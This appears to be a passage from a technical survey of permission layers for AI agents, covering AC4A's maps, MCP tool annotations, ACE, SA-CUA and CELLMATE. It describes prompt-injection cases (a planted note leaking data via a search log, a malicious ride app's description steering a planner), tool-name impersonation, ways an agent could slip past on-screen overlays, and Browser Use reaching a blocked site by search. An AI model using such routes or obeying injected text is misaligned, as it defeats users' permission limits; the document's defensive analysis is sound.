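Sharma and Grossman leave unmapped endpoints to the permission function and suggest that it require broad permissions for them, so that most agents can't use these endpoints. Their tic-tac-toe map only partly does this. If a call doesn't name a game, the map reports access to all games, which is suitably broad, but it reports that access as a read unless the endpoint's name contains "delete". If the developers later added an endpoint called `clear_history`, any agent with permission to read all past games could erase them.

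CiviCRM is stricter, because calling a new API requires permission to administer the entire system unless the API's developer declares a different requirement. AgentField, a platform for running agents, instead allows access when no policy matches. This breaks the rule of fail-safe defaults and is a poor choice for agents because developers often add endpoints and an agent may try any of them.

However, demanding broad permissions can backfire in AC4A. When an agent tries the new endpoint, the dashboard will show the user that the agent needs, say, write permission for every year. A user who wants to get on with the task may grant it, and the permission then applies to every other call as well. It would be safer to refuse calls to unmapped endpoints outright and explain that the application's developers have not yet described them.

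### File paths

Files look like the easiest case because the call's argument seems to name the resource. Sharma and Grossman map a call that reads "/home/user/docs/report.txt" to the chain of directories in that path, ending with the file.

The way developers compare paths affects which files an agent can reach. Suppose an agent has permission for "/home/user" and the difference function checks only whether the requested path begins with those characters. A file in "/home/user2" would pass, although it belongs to somebody else. AC4A's trees encourage developers to compare paths directory by directory, which avoids this problem. Developers also have to handle "..", which means "go up one directory". For example, the path "/home/user/docs/../../user2/diary.txt" starts with the permitted directory but leads to a file outside it.

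Symbolic links are harder to handle because the path doesn't reveal them. A symbolic link is a directory entry that points to a file or directory elsewhere. If "report.txt" in the user's documents links to a password file, the map identifies a document, but the operating system opens the password file. To satisfy coverage, the map has to follow the link before it returns a result. The file service then has to open the same file the map found rather than look up the path again, because somebody could change the link in between. An application that controls both steps can do this, but an outside permission layer that sees only the text of the call can't.

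### Rules about arguments

Progent, which Sharma and Grossman count among the systems closest to their own, AC4A, lets developers write rules about the calls themselves, without a map. A rule might allow an email tool only when the message goes to certain people. Sharma and Grossman object that such a rule applies to a single tool, whereas a permission for a resource applies however the agent reaches it. If a calendar has separate endpoints for listing, searching and exporting events, a developer using Progent would need a rule about June's events for each of them. With AC4A, the user grants access to June once, although the developers still have to map all three endpoints.

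Rules about arguments have the same coverage problem. A rule that allows a calendar call only with dates in June still permits the request that returns whole weeks, including the first days of July. Whoever wrote the rule assumed that June dates return only June data, and that assumption is itself an unwritten map from calls to data. An explicit map seems better, if only because others can examine it.

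OpenFGA, a general-purpose authorisation system, relies on the program that queries it to do part of the mapping. Its documentation describes one task that may send messages to any Slack channel and another that may use only one channel. To check the second task, the calling program's query names the channel and states which tool it belongs to, so OpenFGA doesn't have to store an entry for every channel. But if the calling program reads the wrong argument from the agent's call, OpenFGA will check the wrong channel. The risk is small for a Slack message because the call contains the channel's ID. It would be much larger for a calendar search, because the calling program has to predict which days the results will come from.

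### Testing a map

In the second half of Sharma and Grossman's API demonstration, an agent books a flight for 29 June. The user has granted read permission for flights, so the agent can search. It can't book flight DL 1847 until the user adds create permission for that flight, and it then needs another permission to read the credit card in the wallet.

This is good evidence that, across several applications, the loop enforces what the maps report, but it doesn't show how accurate the maps are in practice. Sharma and Grossman triggered the forbidden requests by hand, some of the prototype's endpoints used a language model to simulate responses, and the paper doesn't compare the maps with what the endpoints actually read or change.

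The booking also shows a limit that better testing wouldn't remove. The permission, `Flight("DL 1847")` with the operation create, contains a flight number but no date, price or number of seats. Airlines commonly use the same number day after day, so the same permission would also allow booking the flight for 30 June, or booking it twice. The map would still be accurate, because the tree has no finer way to describe a booking. Sharma and Grossman acknowledge a similar problem with spending limits. To allow only purchases under 200 dollars, developers would currently have to add "checkout under 200 USD" to the tree as a separate resource type. They plan to add conditions on values later.

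Developers could test a calendar's map with fairly little effort by filling a test account with one recognisable event for each day, calling every endpoint with many combinations of dates, and comparing the events in each reply with the days the map lists. This would catch the 46-day error and the extra days at the end of June. For calls that change data, they would compare the whole calendar before and after the call. They would have to repeat the tests whenever the server changed, and they could still miss a case they hadn't thought to try, such as a user in Tokyo. An outsider with an ordinary account could run many of the same tests without seeing the calendar's code.

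## Relying on what tools say about themselves

AC4A is a research prototype, and applications don't normally come with permission functions for it. An agent usually learns about a tool from a short description by the tool's developer, and whoever writes rules for the agent often has little other information about the tool.

Many of these descriptions follow the *Model Context Protocol* (MCP), an open standard for offering tools to agents. A program called a *server* lists its tools. A *client* on the agent's side shows the list to the language model and sends the model's tool calls to the server. The company behind an application may run the server, but outsiders can write one too.

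Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification's 28 July 2026 revision, gives each tool a name, a description in ordinary language and an *input schema* that defines the arguments it accepts. Developers can add a display title, an output schema that defines the form of the results, and *annotations* about the tool's behaviour.

A calendar server might offer a tool called `search_events`, described as "Search the user's calendar", that takes two dates as arguments. A client can use the tool's schema to reject a call with a missing date, but the schema has no field for which days' events the server will read. A permission layer has to infer those days from the dates, and it will be wrong if the server returns whole weeks.

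### Four hints and a rule about trust

The annotations include four yes-or-no hints, which the maintainers explain in a March 2026 post (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The July revision's list of changes (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026) includes no changes to the hints or their defaults.

| Hint | What "true" means | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't modify its environment | False |
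| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something, not just add to it | True |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments is safe | False |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside entities, not a closed set of data | True |

A client might skip the confirmation prompt for a tool annotated as read-only and show a warning before using one annotated as destructive. But the specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Model Context Protocol's *Variable ToolAnnotationsSchema*, the reference page for the official TypeScript toolkit, states that clients should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers.

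Every hint defaults to the cautious value, so a developer who changes one can only make the tool look safer. A client that applies the defaults therefore loses no protection by ignoring all hints from a server it doesn't trust, though it will ask the user for confirmation more often. But the maintainers report that many servers come without annotations and that clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults. If a client treats a tool without hints as harmless, a dishonest developer can make a dangerous tool look safe by leaving the hints out.

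Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the Model Context Protocol's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag it can't trust. The compromise was to call all such flags hints and let each client decide how much weight to give them. According to the protocol's maintainers, most clients trust any server the user has installed and make no further distinction. The rule therefore has little effect, since a user has normally installed a server before its hints matter.

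Even accurate hints are too coarse for the permissions in AC4A. They describe a tool as a whole, so `search_events` has the same four values whether a call requests events from June or July. Five proposals for new annotations were open in March, including one from GitHub and OpenAI on trust and sensitivity. The maintainers suggest asking whether each proposed annotation is a hint or a contract. If an annotation is useful only when it is true, they would rather put it in the authorisation layer or another component that can enforce it. A permission layer that builds its map from the annotations is treating them as contracts, because the map is right only if they are true.

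### Rules that depend on a name

Progent (2025) allows or refuses each tool call based on the tool's name and arguments. Once a developer has fixed the rules, prompt injection may change which call the agent attempts, but it can't change whether the rules allow that call. To write the rules, the developer still has to know what each tool does and which tool each name refers to.

A tool's name doesn't reliably identify its provider. Under MCP, tool names should be unique within a single server, but two servers may both offer a tool called `search`. The specification recommends that clients add a prefix to tell them apart, and warns against using the server's own name as the prefix because another server may have the same one. *When Tool Names Are Not Identities* (2026) describes an attack in which a hostile server offers a tool with a suitable name, description and schema, and the client sends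 it a request that the user meant for another provider. The attacker doesn't have to break into the legitimate server. A rule that allows `search` without specifying the server would allow that call.

Since July, requests to MCP servers over HTTP must also carry the tool's name in a header, so a gateway can get the name without reading the rest of the message. This will make rules based on names easier to enforce, but a gateway that relies on the header must still identify which server the request is for.

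Arguments can be uninformative too. The specification advises servers that store data between calls, such as a shopping basket, to give the agent an opaque identifier like `bsk_a1b2c3`. This is sensible because it discourages guessing, but a rule that checks only this string can't take the basket's contents into account.

### A search that writes

Suppose a company's notes server offers a tool called `search_notes`, described as "Search the team's notes". The server also records each query in a log that everyone at the company can open, because the developer wanted to show which searches were popular.

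A manager's agent has the following rules. It may call `search_notes` with any query, and it may not create notes or send messages. While preparing for a confidential meeting, the agent searches for "redundancy Priya Shah". In the notation of the coverage condition:

- T(c) = {(notes, read), (search log, create)}
- R(c) = {(notes, read)}
- G = {(notes, read)}

The check passes because R(c) lies within G, and anyone who opens the log, including Priya Shah, can see the query. The rule worked as written, but its author took "search" to mean that the tool only reads.

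The hints may not help. Adding a line to a log modifies the environment, so `readOnlyHint` should be false, but a developer who thinks of the log as an internal detail could easily set it to true. A client that trusts the company's server may then skip the confirmation prompt. The specification recommends showing the user a tool's inputs before the call to prevent leaks, but here the manager would see a reasonable query going to the notes server.

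An attacker could deliberately use the log to obtain private data. The maintainers' post cites the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. A colleague could plant a note telling the agent to use any figures it finds in the manager's files as search terms, and the colleague could then read those figures in the log, even though the manager's rules seem to prevent the agent from communicating externally.

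A rule about the argument can't easily fix this, because the query is free text and words that look harmless may be confidential in context. Blocking the tool would work, but the agent could no longer search. In AC4A, an accurate permission function would include the creation of a log entry in its output, and the layer would block the call until the user granted permission for that too. A better fix is for the developer to offer a search that doesn't store the query, or stores it where only the user can see it.

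### How often descriptions and code disagree

Two large studies in 2026 compared MCP tool descriptions with the code behind them. *Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) automatically analyzed the code of 10,240 servers in 36 categories. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined individual tools on servers written in Python. A third study, *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), assessed the quality of descriptions more broadly.

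| Study | Sample | Method | Mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 10,240 servers | Static analysis of code | About 13% of servers, counting substantial ones |
| Shi and colleagues | 19,200 tools on 2,214 servers | Static analysis, then comparison by a language model | 9.93% of tools; 35.00% of servers had at least one |
| *From Docs to Descriptions* | 10,831 servers | Criteria for good descriptions | 3,449 cases of a parameter description that doesn't fit the schema or code |

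The two server rates aren't directly comparable. Shi and colleagues count a server if any of its tools has a mismatch, and they include tools that do less than described.

For each tool, the researchers collected the name, schema and description, along with the code that runs when an agent calls it, including other functions called within the same project, up to three levels deep. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare this information with the code. They asked it once whether the description and code were consistent and once whether they were inconsistent, because the wording affected its answer. In a sample of real tools, the model found only 47% of the mismatches when asked the first question alone. When asked the second, it found all of them, but about a fifth of the mismatches it reported were not real. When the two answers disagreed, the researchers used a third prompt to decide between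 them.

Of the 19,200 tools, 2,170 had no description. One likely reason is that the Python toolkit can take the description from a code comment, and developers who don't know this leave the comment out. The system flagged 1,907 (11.2%) of the remaining 17,030 tools.

The real rate of mismatches may be somewhat higher. Reviewers checked 200 tools that the system had flagged and 200 that it had passed. They found eight false alarms among the flagged tools and five mismatches among the passed ones. Shi and colleagues report from this sample that the system finds 97% of mismatches. But the system passed about eight times as many tools as it flagged, so an evenly split sample understates the share of mismatches it misses. If five in 200 is typical, it missed about 380 among the 15,123 tools it passed. It would then have found about 83% of mismatches, and the true rate would be nearer 13% of the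 tools with descriptions. These estimates are rough because they rest on only five missed cases.

Not every mismatch is dangerous for a permission layer. The most common kind, at 35.4%, was a description that included features the code lacked. If a tool is described as searching local and cloud files but searches only local ones, it disappoints the user without exceeding its permissions. A mismatch is dangerous when the missing feature is a safeguard. One tool for placing orders on the MAX exchange was described as asking the user for approval first, but its code submitted the order directly. Another was described as executing database queries "safely" but ran any command it received.

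Undeclared side effects were the main fault in 24.8% of the mismatches, or about 470 tools. This category includes heavy use of computing resources as well as leaks and changes to stored data. One tool claimed to convert PDF files locally but uploaded them to an outside service. Another was supposed only to echo a message but added a secret key to its reply. Some tools whose main fault was an undeclared or entirely different function would also have undeclared side effects, so the total could exceed 470.

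The mismatches were also concentrated, with 183 servers, about 8% of the sample, accounting for 60% of them. A user who connects a few well-maintained servers may therefore face much less risk than average, but needs some way to tell which servers those are. Existing security scanners aren't a substitute for comparing descriptions with code. Agent Scan, from the security company Snyk, wasn't built to find this problem, and it raised an alert of at least medium severity for 50 of the 197 mismatches that reviewers had confirmed.

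Stale or careless tool descriptions seem to be a much more common problem than hostile ones. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) searched four public registries and flagged only 18 servers for suspicious tool metadata, counting each registry separately. The search looked for warning signs in the metadata itself, so it could easily miss harmful code with a harmless-looking description.

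A tool's description can also match its code and still be of little use for setting permissions. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) classified the descriptions of 1,856 tools and found that 65% gave only the tool's basic function, as "Search the team's notes" would. Just 7% mentioned security restrictions, guidance against misuse or limits on access.

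### Planning before looking at the tools

*ACE*, by Li, Mallick and colleagues, presented at the NDSS security symposium in February 2026, makes the opposite assumption, that an attacker controls one or more of the applications installed on the user's system, including their code, output, names, descriptions and schemas.

IsolateGPT, an earlier defence, runs each application in its own isolated environment and passes all communication through a central hub. Researchers attacked it in a test where a user asks for the fare between two streets, which can come from either MetroHail or a malicious application, QuickRide. QuickRide's description contains an instruction to leave MetroHail out. The hub's planning model follows it, so the user sees only QuickRide's fare. In another attack, QuickRide returns the claim that fare calculators are being used to distribute drugs, and IsolateGPT stops before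 calling MetroHail and reports a technical error. Isolating the applications from each other did not prevent these attacks because QuickRide's text still reached the model that controlled both.

ACE, short for Abstract-Concrete-Execute, keeps that text away from the main plan by planning in two phases:

1. *Abstract planning.* A language model sees the user's request and, if needed, some trusted background about the agent's environment. It doesn't see the installed applications. It invents the ones it would like to have, each with a description and defined inputs and outputs, and writes a short program that uses them. For a request to email a file, it might invent a file reader and an email sender.
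2. *Concrete planning.* ACE looks for installed applications that can fill these roles. It discards those with dissimilar descriptions, and a language model then judges each remaining pairing separately, so that one application's description can't argue against a rival. ACE also adapts the inputs and outputs where they don't line up. Before anything runs, it checks the complete plan against the user's rules about where data may go.

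During execution, each application runs in isolation and receives only the data its step requires. The program is written in a restricted form of Python, which makes it easier to check before execution.

The main guarantee is that installed applications can't change the overall plan. A hostile description may get its application chosen for a role, and hostile output may send the program down one of its existing branches, but neither can add a step to the program. In the experiments, ACE stopped every attack in two standard collections, InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench, as well as the three new attacks on IsolateGPT.

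ACE doesn't verify that an application matches its description. It still uses descriptions to fill the roles, so it could choose QuickRide as the fare calculator and receive a false fare. In the notes example, the plan would call for a note search, ACE could choose `search_notes`, and the matching would not reveal the log.

The data rules give better protection. If a rule bars the redundancy list from reaching the notes application, ACE can reject a plan that would put a name from the list into a query. This works without any information about the log, because the rule covers whether the application receives the data at all. But somebody has to decide which applications may receive which data, and that decision can be wrong too. If the search tool runs on the user's computer, isolation can also keep it from writing to a shared file, but isolation can't control what a company's own server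 does with a query after receiving it.

This security makes ACE less flexible. The abstract planner can't see what is installed, so it may invent an application that no installed one can replace. Li, Mallick and colleagues reduce this risk by steering the planner towards broad functions such as reading files or processing text. ACE scored above 80% on a set of tool-use tasks from LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, so it remains usable, but not for everything. It also needs language models to invent the applications, write the program and match each invented application to an installed one before the first tool runs.

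So far, ACE handles only single requests and standalone applications, with longer conversations and suites of related applications left to future work. The program can branch on what it finds, but the planner has to write those branches in advance. This works well for "Find a free hour in June" but not for "Deal with whatever Anna asks for in her email", because the planner would have to read the email to know the steps, and ACE's guarantee depends on the planner not reading it.

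## Mapping parts of a web page to the data they show

An agent that works through a browser uses the same pages as a person, so its permission layer needs a map from parts of the page to the data behind them. The browser builds each page from a tree of elements called the *Document Object Model* (DOM). A calendar grid, a month heading and a "Save" button are all elements in this tree.

AC4A uses a configuration file for each page that lists only the elements that need protection. AC4A finds these elements with *selectors*, patterns that web developers mostly use to style pages. For example, `#saveEventBtn` selects the element with the ID "saveEventBtn". In principle, AC4A could treat every element like an API call and have a function return the permissions that element needs, but Sharma and Grossman consider this impractical because a page often has thousands of elements.

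The file links selectors to operations and, separately, to resources. AC4A combines these links to work out which permission an element needs, then runs the same check as for an API call. If the user's grants don't cover that permission, AC4A puts a dark box with a cross over the element before the agent sees the page. It checks again whenever the DOM or the grants change.

### The Outlook configuration

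Sharma and Grossman's configuration for Outlook Calendar protects three parts of the page.

| Part of the page | Selector | Operation | Resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar grid | `div.ZlutZ` | Read | Every day of the month in the heading |
| Save button | `span:contains('Save')` | Write | The day in the "Start date" field |
| New event button | `span:contains('New event')` | Create | Every year |

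The file begins with the address of Outlook's work-week view, which the rest of the entry applies to. The next line marks the entry as "verified", a label that Sharma and Grossman don't explain. Three short lists then assign the selectors in the table to read, write and create.

The last part, called "data", assigns the resources. Users can change the month shown in the grid, so the configuration has to read it from the page. It looks for a button whose `aria-label`, a label for screen readers, contains the words "select to change the month". It takes the first item in the button's text as the month and the second as the year. If the text is "June 2026", the agent needs read permission for every day in June.

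For the Save button, the configuration splits the contents of the "Start date" field at the slashes. From "06/29/2026" it gets the month, day and year, and turns the 06 into "June". The agent therefore needs write permission for 29 June.

This works only if the calendar displays the month before the day. If a British user's calendar displays 7 June as "07/06/2026", the configuration will read it as 6 July. An agent with write permission for 6 July could then save an event on 7 June. The configuration also ignores an event's end date, so an agent with write permission only for 30 June could save a conference that runs from 30 June to 3 July.

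The New event button has the opposite problem. It needs create permission for every year, presumably because the user hasn't chosen a date when the button appears. If a user grants create permission only for 29 June, an API agent can add an event that day, but a browser agent can't open the form. The browser agent would need create permission for every year, plus write permission for 29 June to press Save, and that write permission would also let it change the day's other events. Sharma and Grossman present AC4A as enforcing one set of permissions for both kinds of agent, but under this configuration the same task needs different grants.

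Developers can also put the map in the page itself, using three HTML attributes that AC4A recognises. These specify an element's resource, its operation and whether AC4A must work out the resource while the page runs. This is probably more reliable than a file written by an outsider, because a developer who redesigns the page can move the annotations along with the elements. But it only helps on sites whose developers support AC4A, and they can still annotate a whole grid with a single month.

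### A week in two months

Suppose a user has granted read permission for June 2026, and the agent opens the work week that starts on Monday 29 June. The grid shows two days in June and three in July. If the only heading says "June 2026", the coverage condition fails:

- T(c) = read access to 29 and 30 June and to 1, 2 and 3 July
- R(c) = read access to June
- G = read access to June

R(c) lies within G, so the check passes and the agent sees all the events from 1 to 3 July. This follows from the configuration, but Sharma and Grossman don't report testing it, and it depends on Outlook's heading for that week. If the heading were "July 2026", an agent with permission for July would see the last two days of June, but one with permission for June would not.

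In the browser test, the calendar correctly stayed blocked when the request was for July and access had been granted only for June. But a page headed "July 2026" doesn't test a week that spans both months. Another request in the test was to add an event on 29 June, which falls in such a week.

If the agent also has write permission for June, it could open a meeting on 2 July, change its start date to 30 June and press Save. The configuration would read the new date and require write permission for 30 June, which the agent has. The meeting would disappear from July, although the user never gave the agent access to that month.

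A better map would give each day's column its own entry and take the date from the top of that column. Someone could write the five entries for a work week by hand, but a month view can show 42 days. AC4A's mapping language can't yet loop over elements that a page generates as it runs, though Sharma and Grossman plan to add this feature. Until then, a safer map would require access to both months whenever a week spans two, even though an agent with access to only June would no longer see 29 and 30 June.

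### Elements that no selector matches

If no selector matches an element, AC4A shows it to the agent without requiring permission. Sharma and Grossman chose this default because most of a page is things like headings, logos and navigation, which don't contain protected data. Listing them all would be tedious, and hiding them would make many pages unusable.

The risk is that somebody will forget an element that needs protection. This seems to have happened in the Outlook configuration, which has no entry for deleting an event. If Outlook shows a Delete button when the agent opens a meeting, an agent with only read permission for June could press it. Sharma and Grossman worry about this kind of harm when they imagine an agent that deletes events to make room in a calendar. They tested deletion on their tic-tac-toe page, where the configuration lists the delete buttons, but they report no such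 test in Outlook.

A selector can also stop working without anyone changing the configuration. Sharma and Grossman warn that many sites randomise their IDs and class names, and recommend selectors based on stable labels or visible text. But their selector for the grid, the most sensitive part of the page, is `div.ZlutZ`, which looks like a randomised name. If Microsoft renamed the class, the selector would match nothing, and an agent with no permissions could read the whole grid.

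Selectors based on visible text can fail too. If a user switches Outlook to German, the "Save" button becomes "Speichern", so a selector for "Save" would no longer match it and the button would no longer need a permission.

AC4A shows unmatched elements by default, which is the reverse of Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of fail-safe defaults. If it hid them, a renamed class would make the calendar disappear and users would complain. With the current default, the agent keeps working, perhaps better than before, and the user has no reason to look for a problem. This default is also less cautious than Sharma and Grossman's own advice for APIs, which is to require broad permissions for unmapped calls.

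*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (Seip, Markovinović and Hein, 2026) gives some evidence on the drawbacks of the opposite default. It describes SA-CUA, a system that masks the whole screen and then reveals only what its rules approve. The rules concern who could have written a piece of text, not which month it belongs to, but there is the same choice between hiding and showing whatever the rules don't mention. The paper compares SA-CUA with an earlier method that shows everything except what its rules hide. A language model wrote the rules for both, and the table gives the results on 115 captured web pages when that model was GPT-5.6-Luna.

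| Method | Free text it should have hidden but showed | Items it should have shown but hid |
|---|---|---|
| Shows by default | 36.7% | 4.7% |
| Hides by default (SA-CUA) | 0% | 56.3% |

The default isn't the only difference between the two methods, so it may not explain the whole gap. Still, hiding more than half of the harmless items is a serious drawback, because few people would want a calendar agent that can't see most of the buttons.

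AC4A could get much of the benefit with less work. The configuration could list the elements that must exist at a given address, such as the grid in the work-week view, and AC4A could block the page if the selector for any of them matched nothing. This would catch the renamed class and the German Save button, but not a Delete button that nobody had listed.

### What an overlay stops

The browser demonstration repeats the API demonstration on real websites. The agent began with no permissions and reported that it couldn't view the schedule in Outlook. After the user granted read permission for June, the agent could see the calendar grid and find free time. When it tried to add an event, the form and its Save button stayed covered.

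On Expedia, a travel site, the agent looked for a flight from Seattle to Salt Lake City. With read permission for flights, it could search and see the results, but car rental pop-ups stayed covered. As in the API demonstration, booking the flight and reading the credit card each needed a further permission.

These tests show that the overlays appear and disappear as the grants change. They don't show that covering a button prevents the action behind it. The demonstration agent's language model, GPT-5.4-mini, controls the browser by writing code for pyautogui, a library that can press keys as well as move the mouse. That gives it several possible ways around an overlay:

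- **A keyboard shortcut.** If pressing a key deletes the selected event, the agent doesn't need a Delete button.
- **The Tab key.** A person can move through a page's buttons with Tab and press one with Enter. A box drawn on top of a button doesn't by itself take the button out of that sequence.
- **A direct address.** Many "add to calendar" links open a form with the details already filled in, so an agent could type such an address instead of clicking New event.

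Sharma and Grossman report no test of any of these routes. They advertise more than 100 test scenarios in their code repository, but its overview gives no results. Some of these routes would get an agent only part of the way. For instance, if the agent opened a new event with a shortcut, the page would change, and AC4A would check it again and cover the Save button, so the agent would need a second shortcut to save the event.

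The permission layer intercepts API calls directly, however the agent came to make them. In the browser, AC4A uses overlays instead of blocking what the page sends to the server, so it has no later check to stop an action the agent triggers another way. A check on the network request could cover all three routes.

Seip and colleagues' SA-CUA refuses clicks in masked regions and checks both ends of a drag. It also refuses keyboard input while the selected element is masked, which would stop an agent from tabbing to a covered button and pressing Enter. However, an agent could still select a visible element and then use a shortcut that works anywhere on the page, because the rule depends only on where the input goes, not on what it does.

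An overlay also protects data only from agents that view the page as an image. Some agents read the page's underlying text, which may still contain the covered events. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests, two browser agents could read passwords that the screen displayed only as dots. To hide the July events from such an agent, the layer would have to remove them from everything the agent receives.

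### When an element isn't where it seems to be

Besides the DOM, browsers produce an *accessibility tree*, a simpler description of the page for screen readers and similar tools. SA-CUA uses accessibility trees because they also cover desktop applications, which have no DOM. A map based on this tree can use rules such as "everything inside this container", so its author doesn't have to list every element.

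But Seip and colleagues found that the tree doesn't always match what is on the screen. Web developers can remove an element from the tree with the attribute `aria-hidden` or attach it to a different parent with `aria-owns`. On Booking.com, the tree leaves out the price people see and instead contains a separate copy for screen readers in a collapsed element. On Amazon, a grid of products appears in the tree underneath a legal disclaimer. A permission for the disclaimer would therefore also cover the products, even though they are elsewhere on the page.

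The same thing could happen in a calendar. Suppose a developer used `aria-owns` to attach the column for 1 July to a container labelled "June", perhaps so that a screen reader would read the week in order. If the map required June permission for everything in that container, an agent with permission only for June would also see 1 July.

SA-CUA deals with this by checking positions. A rule that approves a container applies to an element inside it only if the element also lies within the container's area on the screen. The positions in the tree can also be wrong. For example, the tree lists a menu item on Booking.com as two pixels by one. Because SA-CUA masks everything by default, an error like this would normally hide something harmless rather than reveal something private. The error would be dangerous if AC4A used the same check to decide what to cover, because a July event that seemed to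 lie outside the calendar would stay visible.

AC4A's selectors work on the DOM, where `aria-owns` doesn't move anything, so this fault doesn't affect `div.ZlutZ`. But an element's position in the DOM can also be misleading, because developers often attach a pop-up to the end of the page instead of inside the element that opened it. If Outlook did this with a meeting's details, the details would be outside the grid, and the agent would need no permission to read them.

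### How often selectors break

Sharma and Grossman regard writing and maintaining maps as AC4A's main practical limitation. They don't report how often configurations break, but automated website tests also use selectors to find buttons and fields, and they also fail when a page changes.

The best figures come from Kluge and Stocco (2025), in *Web Element Relocalization in Evolving Web Applications*. They followed elements on the home pages of 30 popular sites from September 2018 to September 2023 and compared versions four months apart, which gave 10,376 pairs of old and new elements. For each pair, they checked whether the element's ID, its full path from the top of the page, and a shorter relative path each still found the element.

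| After four months | All 30 sites | Microsoft Office |
|---|---|---|
| All still worked | 54.7% | 50.2% |
| Only the full path broke | 26.0% | 45.5% |
| All broke | 19.4% | 4.3% |

All three methods broke for 0.5% of the pairs from the US Postal Service but 45.8% of those from AccuWeather. The figures include only elements that still existed in the newer version. Home pages may also change more or less often than a calendar behind a login.

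Selectors that use labels, as Sharma and Grossman recommend, can also break. Kluge and Stocco found that an element's `aria-label` kept the same value in 82% of cases. AC4A can do somewhat better because it can search for part of a label, so a change elsewhere in the label wouldn't break the match.

The Outlook configuration depends on five selectors, three for the parts it protects and two for the values it reads. If each had a 4.3% chance of breaking in four months, as on the Office home page, the chance of at least one breaking would be about 20% in four months and 48% in a year. At the average rate for all 30 sites, the chance would be 66% in four months. These estimates are rough because they treat the five selectors as independent and AC4A uses different kinds of selector. But they suggest that somebody would have to check the file several times a year for every application a user connects.

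In *ReproBreak*, Santos de Moura, Adamietz and colleagues (2026) searched 359 open-source projects that test web pages automatically and found 9,572 changes to selectors in 211 of them. Developers sometimes update a selector that still works, so the researchers restored the old one and reran the test. Of the 580 changes they could check this way, 449 (77%) were real breaks. More than half of these came from a single project, so the percentage may not hold elsewhere. They also cite an earlier study in which fragile selectors caused 73.6% of 1,065 test failures.

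These developers were working on their own applications, and a broken selector usually made a test fail, so they noticed. Someone outside Microsoft who maintains an AC4A configuration for Outlook has neither advantage. When a selector in that file finds nothing, AC4A simply leaves the element uncovered.

A selector can also match the wrong element, which a check for missing elements wouldn't detect. In September 2022, one selector on Zoom's home page matched a button for calling a telephone number. Kluge and Stocco found that four months later, after a redesign, it matched the "Support" button. In AC4A, a mistake like this would put the box over a harmless button and leave the intended button uncovered.

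Software can repair many broken selectors by comparing an element's old text, position and other properties with those of every element on the new page. The best version that Kluge and Stocco tested found 98.8% of the elements for which all three methods had failed. But the method always picks some element, even if the right one is no longer on the page. Their software can warn developers when the best match is poor, and a permission layer could respond to that warning by hiding the page until somebody has checked the map.

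## Checking network requests instead of clicks

An agent can delete a calendar event by clicking a button, using a keyboard shortcut or opening a URL directly, but in each case the browser normally has to send a network request to the calendar's server. A permission layer can check these requests instead of covering buttons.

### The semantic gap

A user's limits on a browser agent concern things like purchases and emails, but the agent acts through screen positions and keystrokes. *CELLMATE* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) calls this problem the *semantic gap*. It points out that a rule allowing clicks only at position (246, 1023) would make no sense, because what is there depends on the site, the state of the page and the screen resolution.

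*Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps* (2026) describes the classic version of the problem, in which a tool monitors a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) from outside. The tool reads raw bytes, but its rules are about the operating system's files and programs, so it has to infer those from the bytes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes the gap in agents to missing layers. On an ordinary computer, the kernel can restrict which files a browser writes, and the browser controls which cookies go to which site, so each layer enforces the rules it has the information to apply. Agents turn a high-level instruction into low-level actions without such layers in between.

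Restricting the agent's tools doesn't solve this. Meng and colleagues blocked Browser Use, a browser agent, from opening Hacker News with its navigation tool. The agent searched DuckDuckGo for the site's top stories instead. Nobody could list every sequence of actions that leads to a given site, especially when attackers can add their own links to a page.

Requests are usually easier to interpret than clicks. Browsers and servers communicate using the HTTP protocol, and each request has a *method* (such as GET or POST), an address, and sometimes a body with more data. A POST request to GitLab's address for SSH keys adds a key to the user's account, no matter how the agent triggered it.

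A check can also be too low-level to distinguish harmless actions from harmful ones. *AgentBouncer* (2026), a system for confining programming agents, monitors their requests to the operating system. At that level, installing a software package and sending secrets to an attacker both look like an encrypted connection to a numerical address. AgentBouncer therefore forces outside traffic through a proxy that can read each request's method, address and body. CELLMATE gets this information from inside the browser.

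### Sitemaps and policies

CELLMATE is a Chrome extension that intercepts every request from the agent's browser session. Meng and colleagues considered two other methods. One, Chrome's debugging interface, works only if someone starts the browser in a special mode, which rules out agents built into the browser. The other, replacing the functions that a page uses to send requests, misses ordinary navigation, and the page can restore the original functions. An extension avoids both problems, although CELLMATE relies on no other extension intercepting requests at the same time.

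The application's developers supply an *agent sitemap*, which lists and names the security-relevant requests. They also supply policies that use those names. A policy can allow an action, deny it, or allow it on a condition. The table shows part of the Amazon example.

| Request | Name in the sitemap | Available policy |
|---|---|---|
| GET the cart page | ViewCart | Allow |
| POST a change to the cart | UpdateCart | Allow |
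| POST an order | PlaceOrder | Allow if the total is within a limit |

With these names, policy writers don't have to deal with the details of each request. If Amazon changes an address, its developers update one sitemap entry and leave the policies unchanged.

When the user enters a task, a language model predicts which sites the agent needs. For each site, it selects the smallest sufficient set of policies and fills in any limits. The model sees only the task and the policies, so a hostile web page can't influence its choice. The user can adjust the selection before confirming it.

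### A 50-dollar limit on Amazon

Suppose a user asks the agent to look at the Amazon cart and check out if the total is under 50 dollars, and the cart comes to 60 dollars. CELLMATE handles this as follows:

1. The sitemap has an entry called PlaceOrder. It matches POST requests to Amazon addresses that contain `/checkout/p/` and, further along, `/spc/place-order`.
2. The entry defines a value called `totalAmount` and gives a selector for finding it on the checkout page.
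3. A policy called `purchase_amount_leq` applies to PlaceOrder. It runs a short function that compares `totalAmount` with a limit, `maxAmount`.
4. The language model selects this policy and the one for viewing the cart, and sets `maxAmount` to 50. The user confirms.
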